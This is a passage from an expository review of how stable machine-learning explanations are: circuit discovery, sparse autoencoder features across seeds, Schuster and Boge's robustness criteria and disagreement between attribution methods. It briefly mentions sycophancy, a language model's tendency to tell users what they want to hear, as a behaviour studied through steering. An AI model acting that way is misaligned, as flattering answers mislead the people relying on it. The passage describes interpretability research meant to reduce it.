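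EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀)/K · Σ gₖ

Wu and colleagues: Σ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Here aₖ is the connection's value at step k, gₖ is the gradient there, and K is the number of steps. If an income rises from 0 to $50,000 in the first of two steps and to $60,000 in the second, with gradients of 10 and 0, EAP-IG gives 30 points, while the new rule gives the correct 50. In tests on samples of 1,000 prompts, the new rule produced circuits that overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful.

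*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found stable circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things. Circuits from three different samples had overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 in each of four models, including ones with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Low overlap therefore isn't inevitable, even in models larger than those Méloux and colleagues tested.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

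Two circuits with equal errors may not do the same thing, since they could fail on different prompts. The errors also vary with the test set. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested the same circuit on two resampled test sets and found a typical difference in faithfulness of 5.6 points, so resampling alone could explain a difference between 19 and 20 per cent.

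A more direct test is to run each circuit on the inputs used to find the other. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task in which a model sees "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from common to rare, and added a mixed control group. They searched for a circuit three times per group in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger.

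Connections found for only one band also helped with the others, so a researcher who compared only the lists might wrongly conclude that the model copies rare words in a special way. In every model but the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also exchanged internal activity between runs with common and rare words, and the copying still worked. To check that their tests could detect real differences, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished the rules.

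They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, as ACDC does in the max example. Their evidence covers connections between components, so a mechanism could still differ at particular word positions or in the features inside a component.

The choice of test can make a circuit seem more accurate than it is. When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

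*Explanation Multiplicity*, by contrast, found that circuits obtained with different defensible settings also behaved differently. Their agreement was only 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The circuits still carried some information, since their instability was 0.27 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. Both studies could be right, because one varied the inputs and the other varied the settings. Differences in behavior were also largest for the smallest circuits, which may each contain only a fragment of the mechanism.

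Sometimes a method is right to return different circuits for different prompts. Wu and colleagues scored the connections in GPT-2 small for 1,000 subject-verb prompts written from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. If the model uses different routes for different sentence patterns, a method that returned the same circuit for both groups would violate EMR-2. A circuit averaged over all the templates may not describe how the model handles any of them, just as an average explanation of several retrained classifiers may not describe any one classifier. Méloux and colleagues found high overlap for paraphrases, but they compared circuits for whole datasets and did not paraphrase this task, so their result doesn't contradict this one.

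### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks have parts that are hard to interpret, because a single component or neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a few active features at a time. If v is the list of numbers that represents a word at some layer, the SAE calculates

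z = σ(W_enc·v + b_enc)

v̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The first line turns v into feature activations z, and the second uses them to rebuild v. There are many more features than numbers in v, but σ keeps most of the activations at zero. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights to make ‖v − v̂‖² small. In a ReLU SAE, an extra penalty on the sum of the activations keeps most features inactive. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

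An SAE's weights start at random values, and different starting points can lead to different sets of features that rebuild v about equally well.

To compare two runs, researchers must first match their features, since feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose feature A1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to B1 and B2, and A2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.3. Both are most similar to B1, but the algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.8 + 0.85 is more than 0.9 + 0.3.

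Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both pair it with the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, but a match is still very unlikely to be chance. Random directions in a 768-dimensional space, as in GPT-2 small, have cosine similarities of around 0.04 in magnitude.

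Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their features. The figure was 42 per cent for SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Comparing more runs increased the share of matched features only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one run's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

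ReLU SAEs shared more features between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. SAEs shared fewer features when they were larger or allowed more features to be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap.

Features found in only one run can still be interpretable. One such feature in the Pythia SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other run pointed in an almost unrelated direction, with a cosine of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up a model's activity rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

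### Stable features and reproducible subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what distinguishes the features that come back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

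p̂ = number of SAEs with a match / 95

The average p̂ was about 0.75. This is much higher than the sharing rates of Paulo and Belrose, who used other models and layers and also required the encoder directions to match. Most features were at the extremes. About 52 per cent were stable, with p̂ of at least 0.95, and 10 per cent were unstable, with p̂ of at most 0.05.

The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4 and 32 per cent. Unstable features therefore respond more to spelling and punctuation, and stable ones more to grammar and meaning.

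Gerasimov and colleagues also switched features off and measured how well the SAE rebuilt the activity and how well GPT-2 then predicted the next word. Unstable features are active less often, so they removed four unstable features for each stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage, so these carry most of the signal. But the test measures average damage on ordinary text, so a feature that matters only in a rare situation could look unimportant even if an auditor needs it.

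The unstable features turned out to have something in common across runs. Individually they rarely reappeared, but together they covered nearly the same region of the space. An example with three dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose one run finds features along the three axes, and another finds

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

These three directions are at right angles to each other and span the same space as the axes, so the two subspaces agree completely. But the cosine between one of these directions and an axis is always 2/3 or −1/3, so no feature has a match at a threshold of 0.7 when the two lists are compared.

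In GPT-2, the unstable features took up 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, by the paper's measure. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of the variation in any set of directions. The more convincing result is that the main directions from one run described another run's unstable features nearly as well as that run's own main directions did.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They caution that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

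In a control experiment, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 had few stable features, but automatic descriptions of their features could still score well. Stability is therefore worth measuring, because someone who checked only the descriptions might not have noticed that the model had learned nothing.

### Training for stability

In the GPT-2 experiments, more training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after 10 billion words and word pieces. The type of SAE makes a larger difference. Explained variance measures how well an SAE rebuilds the model's activity, where 1 is a perfect score.

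| Type of SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60% |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable but rebuild the activity least accurately. The last two rows suggest that this trade-off isn't fixed. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, rebuilds the activity as well as TopK does and has a third as many unstable features, though it uses more features at a time.

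Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights to the training objective:

λ · (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

They tested it with three seeds on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. By Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, the proportion of live features shared across seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But about 90 per cent of the features died, meaning that their weights shrank to almost nothing. At one sparsity level, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

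Steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity to change its text, succeeded in 13.0 per cent of trials with the penalised SAE and 6.3 per cent without the penalty. The 13.0 per cent figure excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE because they had no valid description. Counting all their trials as failures would lower it to 8.0 per cent. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by bringing the SAE to a suitable size. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features would test this, but they leave that to future work.

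*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proposes a training method that steers groups of features towards target activation frequencies, and also finds that its features are more consistent than TopK's. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the features from several runs, remove near-duplicates, and start a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but this approach requires training several SAEs first. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should report feature consistency across runs as a standard measure of an SAE's quality.

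### Parts, subspaces and effects

A method can select different features when its examples change and still have nearly the same effect on the model. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds a steering direction from circuits of SAE features. It resampled the examples for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and the resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.58. The steering directions built from them had a cosine similarity of 0.97, and the reduction in sycophancy hardly changed (0.073, with a standard deviation of 0.003). Each direction averages over many features, so it matters little which ones are included. The standard deviation is a rough estimate because it comes from only two samples.

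| What stays the same | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The list of parts | Naming, counting or comparing particular connections or features | Whether these parts cause the behaviour |
| The subspace | Monitoring or removing a whole region of activity | Which directions in it stand for single concepts |
| The causal effect | Predicting what an intervention will do | Whether the model normally works this way, and by which route |

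Matched features that point in similar directions may not have similar effects on the output when removed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the two measures separately. In the image model it studies, a larger share of matched features have similar effects in a late layer than in a middle one. How features are matched seems to matter less. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) paired features in another image model first by direction and then by the images that activated them, and the methods it compared ranked in the same order for consistency both times.

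A researcher can also make a result look stable by describing it more coarsely. If the whole network is treated as the circuit, the overlap between runs is 1 and there is no error, but the circuit explains nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a milder version of this. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts for one task, but they overlapped heavily with the circuits for other tasks, and removing one damaged the other tasks as much as its own. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but shared few neurons across prompts. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks do well on EMR-1 and badly on EMR-2, while the neuron circuits do the reverse.

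How consistent features must be across runs depends on the claim. A developer who wants to make a model less sycophantic can accept different features in each run, as long as the effect on the text stays the same and the model's other abilities do not suffer. An auditor who wants to show that a model has no feature for deception needs a stable and complete list of features, which is much harder to get. A search through one Pythia SAE would miss many features that appear only in other runs, and even nine runs did not find them all.

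## Why a method's own stability comes before agreement between methods

Schuster and Boge want users to check each method for explanation method robustness (EMR) before comparing it with others. Suppose a bank doubts LIME's explanation for a rejected applicant and runs SHAP as well. If both methods put debt first, the bank might take that as confirmation, and if they differ, it might conclude that one of them is wrong. Either conclusion is risky if LIME or SHAP might have given a different answer on another run. Schuster and Boge's argument draws on an older debate in the philosophy of science about when agreement counts as evidence.

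### Agreement as evidence in science

The biologist Richard Levins raised the question in 1966 for mathematical models of populations. All such models simplify nature, so any result might come from the simplifications. Levins wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted by Schuster and Boge). He suggested studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways, and putting more trust in results they all share.

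In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to instruments, experiments and observation in general. For example, if three detectors each give a false alarm 10 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three will do so at once only 0.1 per cent of the time. If they share a faulty power supply, the figure could be as high as 10 per cent. Wimsatt warned that methods can seem independent when they aren't.

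Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober turned this worry into an objection to Levins in 1993. If biologists knew that one of their models was true, anything all the models implied would also be true. But when every model is false, a result they agree on may come from a shared assumption rather than from nature. Michael Weisberg answered in 2006 by limiting what agreement can establish. On his account, researchers identify the structure the models share and conclude that, other things being equal, the result follows wherever that structure exists. For example, many models of predators and prey imply that killing both indiscriminately increases the prey's share of the population. Researchers still need ordinary data to find out whether a real population has the required structure.

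Koray Karaca distinguishes two kinds of robustness in experiments. A finding has result robustness if different procedures reproduce it, and a procedure has procedure robustness if it keeps working as intended when its inputs vary. Schuster and Boge note that this resembles their own distinction between ER and EMR. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske drew a similar distinction in 1959. They defined reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, while validity required agreement between very different ways. They also thought tests of different traits should not agree too closely, because such agreement suggests that the tests measure something else, such as a habit of answering "yes".

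### The criterion for agreement

Schuster and Boge's criterion for ER compares the same two explanations. X(z) is one method's explanation of case z, and X̂(z) is another method's, which φ converts into a form comparable with the first.

ER-1: d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

ER-2: if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > γ, then d(X(zᵢ), φ(X̂(zⱼ))) > κ

ER-1 requires the two methods to explain the same case in nearly the same way. ER-2 requires one method's explanation of a case to differ from the other method's explanation of a very different case. Two methods that draw the same bright disc on every photograph pass ER-1 but fail ER-2. As with EMR, there are versions for whole models and a probabilistic version that allows some exceptions, and the user sets the thresholds.

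The conversion φ affects how much two methods appear to disagree. For the rejected applicant, the gradient is (0, −7, −8, +2) for income, debt, late payments and years in the job, and occlusion gives (+50, −28, −16, +6). Most of the difference comes from units. If φ multiplies each component of the gradient by the feature's value, the result is (0, −28, −16, +6), which differs from occlusion only for income, because income is above the cap. Schuster and Boge admit that finding φ is not trivial, but they think a suitable one usually exists. Their example is Shap-CAM, which turns Shapley values into heatmaps that users can compare with other heatmaps.

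The criterion applies only to methods with the same goal. Schuster and Boge say it would make no sense to compare a SHAP explanation of a whole model with a LIME explanation of one decision. This condition prevents unfair failures, but it also lets a user dismiss almost any disagreement by deciding afterwards that the methods had different goals. The user should therefore state the goal before running the methods.

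### The argument for checking stability first

Schuster and Boge argue that because there is no known correct explanation to compare against, consistency is generally the only available way to increase trust in an explanation. That is somewhat too strong, since users can also alter the inputs and see whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. But such tests have their own weaknesses, so consistency remains important.

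The next premise is that an explanation is unlikely to be an artefact of one method if methods with different sources of error agree on it. This is Levins's idea, and Orzack and Sober's objection applies to it. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and exact SHAP both give the rejected applicant (+50, −20, −8, +6). With the average applicant as the baseline, both give (+10, −12, −6, −4), so the contribution of her years in the job changes from +6 to −4. The bank can't use the methods' agreement to choose a baseline, because both methods take the baseline from the user.

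Schuster and Boge add that several methods can agree by accident or for the wrong reasons, and conclude that each method must first be robust on its own. This is the weakest step in their argument. EMR does not address errors that stable methods share, as the two baselines show. It does help with accidental agreement, but a user could also deal with that by working out how likely it is.

Schuster and Boge also argue that EMR alone is not enough, because if several methods all satisfy it and still contradict each other, nobody can trust what any of them returns. A user should therefore establish EMR for every method and then compare their explanations. They call their study purely conceptual. The experiments they cite show that failures of EMR or ER damage trust in explanations, but not how often methods that satisfy both are right. They suggest measuring this with benchmarks where the correct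 explanation is known.

One version of the claim that stability comes first can be proved without an experiment. Suppose LIME and SHAP explanations are within ε of each other for every choice of seeds. Any two LIME runs are then within ε of the same SHAP run, so they are within 2ε of each other. Agreement across all seeds therefore guarantees that each method is stable. If two LIME runs differ by more than 2ε, at least one of them must differ from SHAP by more than ε. The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as Euclidean distance, but not for one minus the cosine. A similar proof shows that if two methods satisfy ER-1 and ER-2 for all cases, each must satisfy EMR-2 with a threshold of κ − ε.

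In practice, however, a bank usually has one run of each method. The proof doesn't show how much the bank can infer from a single agreement or disagreement, but three calculations help to answer that.

### How noise can look like disagreement

Suppose that each score consists of a stable part and noise that changes with the seed. A method's rerun reliability is the correlation between two of its runs on the same input. If the noise in one method is independent of the noise in the other, the correlation between the methods is

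observed correlation = correlation of the stable parts · √(reliability₁ · reliability₂)

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this correction for attenuation in 1904. If two methods have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 and would agree perfectly without noise, their single runs have an expected correlation of about 0.55, the square root of the product of the reliabilities. A user who sees that figure might conclude that the methods explain the model differently, when noise causes all of the difference.

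The formula also works backwards. An observed correlation of 0.40 implies that the stable parts correlate at 0.73, while an observed 0.10 implies only 0.18, so noise can't excuse every disagreement. A more direct check is to average several runs of each method, which raises the limit:

| Runs averaged per method | Reliability, first method | Reliability, second method | Highest expected correlation |
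|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

If the observed correlation rises with the limit, the methods already agreed, but if it levels off well below the limit, their explanations really are different.

A similar limit applies to the top feature. If two runs of one method give the same top feature in 50 per cent of cases, and two runs of another do so in 60 per cent, the two methods can agree on it in at most 55 per cent of cases on average. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues on the Give Me Some Credit data, two KernelSHAP runs gave the same top feature in about 57 per cent of comparisons. Even a perfectly stable second method could have matched KernelSHAP in at most 76 per cent of cases on that data.

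The formula assumes that the two methods have independent noise. If LIME and KernelSHAP use the same random variants of the input, their errors may be correlated, and the methods may agree more closely than the limit allows. Fixing the seed also makes the calculation invalid, because it raises the measured reliability to 1 without removing the error.

### How searching produces agreement

Noise can also create agreement. Suppose two methods have nothing in common and each names one of ten features at random as the main reason. They match 10 per cent of the time. If a user keeps the first result and tries five independent settings of the second method, the chance of at least one match is

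1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent

With ten settings, the chance of a match is 65 per cent. If the user runs both methods five times and accepts a match between any two runs, the chance is about 92 per cent. A report that mentions only the matching pair would present the explanation as confirmed.

A method that is stable across settings identifies the same feature at all five, so searching through them leaves the chance of an accidental match at 10 per cent. This is a good reason to include settings in EMR as well as inputs and models.

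The user can also deal with the problem by choosing the settings in advance or reporting all five results. A stricter definition of agreement helps too. If both methods must name the same three features out of ten, in any order, two random lists have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching, and five tries raise that to 4 per cent. A user can therefore guard against accidental agreement without a stable method, as long as readers know how many settings the user tried.

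### Agreement between unstable methods

Unstable methods can provide strong evidence when they agree. Suppose again that one of ten features is the correct main reason. Two independent methods each identify it half the time and otherwise return one of the nine wrong features at random. The chance that both are right is 0.5 · 0.5 = 25 per cent. The chance that both return the same wrong feature is 0.5 · 0.5 · 1/9, or about 2.8 per cent. They therefore agree in about 27.8 per cent of cases, and are right in 25/27.8 = 90 per cent of those.

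Two runs of either method would also match only 27.8 per cent of the time, so both methods are very unstable. Yet a user who knew only one method's answer would be 50 per cent confident in it, and a second method's agreement would raise that confidence to 90 per cent. The strict claim that agreement between unstable methods is worthless is therefore wrong.

The result depends on the assumptions, though, as other values show:

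| How often each method is right | Wrong answers | Methods agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Spread evenly over nine features | 28% | 90% |
| 50% | Always the same wrong feature | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | Spread evenly over nine features | 11% | 36% |
| 10% | Spread evenly over nine features | 10% | 10% |

If both methods tend to make the same mistake, or if each is right only as often as a random guess, an answer they agree on is no more likely to be right than an answer from one method. Without an answer key, the user doesn't know which row applies. Rerunning one method until it agrees with the other also weakens the evidence. If the user runs the first method once and the second up to five times, stopping when the answers match, the matching answer is right only 80 per cent of the time, even in the most favourable row.

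In that row, the user doesn't really need a second method. Two matching runs of one method would also be right 90 per cent of the time, because its errors are independent between runs. In 20 runs it would name the correct feature about ten times and each wrong feature about once. The most frequent answer would therefore almost always be right, and it would hardly change if the user did another 20 runs, so it would be stable even though single runs are not. A second method is more useful against errors that the first method makes on every run, provided that it doesn't share them.

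Before users treat agreement or disagreement between methods as evidence, they need to know how much each method varies across seeds and defensible settings, and they must reduce that variation or allow for it in their conclusions. Individual agreements can be informative even when the variation is large. A bank that wants its two methods to agree on every run needs to meet the stricter condition that each method itself varies little, because the 2ε argument then applies.

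Responsiveness is a stricter requirement. If a program gives income as the explanation for every applicant, a second method agrees with it whenever that method also gives income. The bank learns no more from the agreement than from the second method alone. Stable methods that don't respond to the model, such as some of those that failed the randomisation tests, are therefore less useful for comparison than noisy methods that are right more often than chance.

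### Disagreement among practitioners

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most counted it as a disagreement if two methods gave different top features, signs, or feature orders. All but one thought the scores themselves were not directly comparable across methods.

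Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used two tabular datasets, a set of news texts and a set of photographs. One tabular dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants with seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On the news texts, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10 per cent of their top 11 words in the same positions.

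Sampling noise is unlikely to explain these results. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, or used far more than earlier work recommended. KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 coalitions on COMPAS, so its scores had no sampling error, and the plain gradient never has any. The limit in Spearman's formula was therefore probably close to 1. Methods can be stable across seeds and still contradict each other, which supports the claim that EMR is not enough. However, the experiment didn't establish stability across baselines or neighbourhood widths.

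Some of the agreement they found is less informative than it looks. On COMPAS, the overlap between two methods' top five features is relatively high, but the dataset has only seven features. Any two sets of five must therefore share at least three, and random sets share 71 per cent on average. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP reached a rank correlation of 0.90, but both fit a linear formula to the effects of switching the same image regions on and off. Orzack and Sober would ask how much of that agreement comes from the shared design.

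In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time it was an option and gradient times input 7 per cent. A third of their reasons were about the method's theory, reputation or publication date, and another third were about how well the explanation matched intuition. Of the fourteen participants who said they met such disagreements at work, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two would use a measure such as faithfulness.

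Researchers still use agreement between methods as a sign of quality. *EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026), a study of explanations for time series, includes it among its evaluation criteria. Because each method's own stability comes first, an agreement score should be reported with how much each method's explanations vary between reruns.

### Letting a test decide

Faithfulness tests could reasonably help a user choose between conflicting explanations, as two participants suggested, by showing which one follows the model more closely, but these tests have settings too. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) examines them using a version of the deletion test in which a faster fall in the classifier's score gives a lower, and better, total. The user chooses how many pixels to remove at a time, what to replace them with, and whether to rescale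 the attributions.

The table shows results for a classifier of handwritten digits. Both columns use the same explanation methods and differ only in what replaces the removed pixels.

| Method | Replaced with random noise | Replaced with a blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first with the blurred replacement. Researchers commonly use both replacements, so someone who prefers LRP could report only the blurred result without saying anything false. On a set of small chest X-rays, Wickstrøm and colleagues found settings that put each of the three methods first, although KernelSHAP won by only 19.55 to 19.95.

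They allowed 18 combinations of settings. If the three methods were equally good and each combination produced an independent random ranking, any given method would have a 99.9 per cent chance of coming first at least once. The combinations aren't independent, but the figure shows how much freedom a user has. But on ImageNet, the gradient stayed first even when Wickstrøm and colleagues chose settings to favour LRP or KernelSHAP, so the test's rankings aren't arbitrary everywhere.

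They propose ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This leaves little room for picking a convenient setting, but it takes a lot of computation, and the user still chooses which combinations to include. On this measure, LRP scored slightly better than KernelSHAP across all datasets (0.29 against 0.31, where lower is better), but the difference is very small relative to the standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31.

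*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compares 17 methods using 20 evaluation measures and reports that the performance of the five best methods held up under reasonable changes to the methods' own settings. This doesn't contradict the study by Wickstrøm and colleagues, who changed the settings of the test. Klein and colleagues also found that a method's rank depends on the choice of test. For occlusion and three other methods, different measures of the same quality agreed on the method's rank significantly better than chance in only about 27 per cent of cases. A user who wants to settle a disagreement between methods with a test should therefore check the test's stability as carefully as the methods'.

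### Combining explanations

A user can combine several explanation methods instead of choosing one. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) use ten methods to rank the patches of an image, then combine the rankings with voting rules. One rule, the Borda count, gives each patch points according to its place in each ranking. The mathematical guarantees for such rules assume that the rankings are independent and that a ranking becomes exponentially less likely the further it is from the correct one.

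Xu and colleagues point out that explanations of the same model are never fully independent. They trained models on separate parts of the data and found no meaningful difference from models trained on the same data, so they regard the problem as minor. But their experiment didn't change the assumptions that the explanation methods share, such as how to represent a missing pixel, and those could still push several methods towards the same mistake.

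Combining all ten methods didn't always help. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy after masking the top 20 patches was 0.34 for the best single method and 0.35 for the Borda count, where lower is better. When Xu and colleagues first selected a few leading explanations that fitted the assumed error pattern, the Borda count improved to 0.31. On a related measure based on changed predictions, the best single method still did better, at 0.34 against 0.37. The result supports screening methods before combining them, but Xu and colleagues screened for the error pattern, not for each method's stability. Dropping the weakest methods might also have helped under any rule.

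*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a more radical approach and changes the model, letting developers control during training how much explanation methods disagree about it. This may be useful if it leads to a simpler model, because methods with the same baseline tend to agree when a model is nearly linear. But once developers have trained for agreement, it is much weaker evidence that the explanations are correct.

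### Two methods and three X-ray models

Two methods can disagree about which model has stable explanations, just as they can disagree about the reasons for a prediction. Elangovan and Ting (2026) give an example in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. For the first ten rounds of training, they adjusted only the final part of each network, and for the next ten they also adjusted deeper layers. They then compared heatmaps from rounds 8 and 19, using the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly in both rounds.

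The two methods used, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, are relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in the network's internal maps separately, while Grad-CAM++ gives each whole map one weight. The table shows the overlap (IoU) between the regions highlighted in the two rounds.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

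InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 looks most stable with Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times, although Elangovan and Ting describe the change as a complete reversal. They conclude that nobody should claim a model's explanations are stable without naming the explanation method, just as nobody should claim statistical significance without naming the test.

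That recommendation is sensible, but the ranking also depends on how they measure similarity. They also report the correlation between the heatmaps from the two rounds. By that measure, ResNet50V2, the network they call a universal failure, is the most stable with both methods, at 0.40 and 0.51. Anyone making a claim about stability therefore has to name the similarity measure too.

It isn't clear that a high overlap is good here, either. The networks improved between the two rounds, so a faithful method might have had to return different heatmaps. Elangovan and Ting also didn't compare the LayerCAM heatmaps directly with the Grad-CAM++ ones. DenseNet201's scores were similar, at 0.699 and 0.690, so both methods' heatmaps changed by about the same amount, but the two methods could still have highlighted different parts of the lung.

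The experiment complicates Schuster and Boge's order of work, because EMR established for Grad-CAM++ on one network may not hold for the next. A hospital has to repeat the check for each network it wants to explain.

### Different answers to different questions

Some researchers don't see disagreement between methods as a problem. On this view, which Elangovan and Ting discuss, each method defines importance differently, so disagreement is expected and can reveal more about the model than one method could. Krishna and colleagues' results offer some support. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how the output responds to a change in a feature, whereas the other two estimate how much the feature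 contributed to the output. It would be hard to explain why the disagreement follows this distinction so closely if it were only noise.

Elangovan and Ting accept part of this view but think it strengthens their case. They argue that if each method measures something different, one method's stability is not evidence of the others', and researchers need several methods to describe a model properly. They also object that a hospital has to act, so somebody must decide which result to use when one method suggests that a network's explanations are stable and another suggests that they aren't.

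The objection is weaker if the hospital knows what it wants to find out. Doctors who want to know which region of an X-ray would change the diagnosis if it looked different need a method that measures that, and the other method's result is irrelevant to their decision. If two methods are meant to measure the same thing and still disagree, a difference in purpose can't explain the disagreement, and Schuster and Boge's criterion applies.

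Treating disagreement as information also makes each method's own stability more important. For the rejected applicant with an income of $60,000, the gradient gives income a score of 0 and SHAP gives it +50. From the two scores together, the bank can tell her that her income supplied most of her points, but that earning more would not get her the loan. Small errors in her records wouldn't affect this contrast. But for an applicant just above the income cap, a small correction to the records could change the gradient and make the same advice wrong.
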